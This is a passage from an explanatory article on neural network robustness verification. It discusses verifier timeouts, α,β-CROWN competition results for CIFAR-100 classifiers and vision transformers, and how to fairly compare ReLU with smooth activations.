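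Across all six networks, about one in nine of the properties without a counterexample were still undecided after nearly 17 minutes, even though training had made these networks easier to verify. Verification timed out more than twice as often on the wide CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 as on the standard one. Wider sigmoid and GELU networks also left more instances unresolved. A complete verifier will eventually give an answer for a ReLU network, but it may not do so within a practical time limit.

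These figures can't measure how much harder smooth operations make verification. The closest comparison in the competition is between the CIFAR-100 classifiers and the vision transformers, because the same team proposed both, removed the easy images and set a 100-second limit for each. Leaving out the counterexamples it found, α,β-CROWN proved 58% of the CIFAR-100 instances in 2025 and 76% in 2026, against 62.5% and 61.5% for the transformers. But the CIFAR-100 networks have over 30 times as many parameters and differ in training, architecture and number of classes, so the similar percentages don't show that smooth operations make no difference.

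A fair test would train the same architecture with ReLU and with the smooth activation, using the same data and training method. It would train each version several times, because the weights differ with every run, and then compare the share of instances proved among those where an attack finds no counterexample. Anyone who is free to retrain their network can run this test on it. If the ReLU version is just as accurate and the verifier settles more of its properties, it is the better one to deploy.
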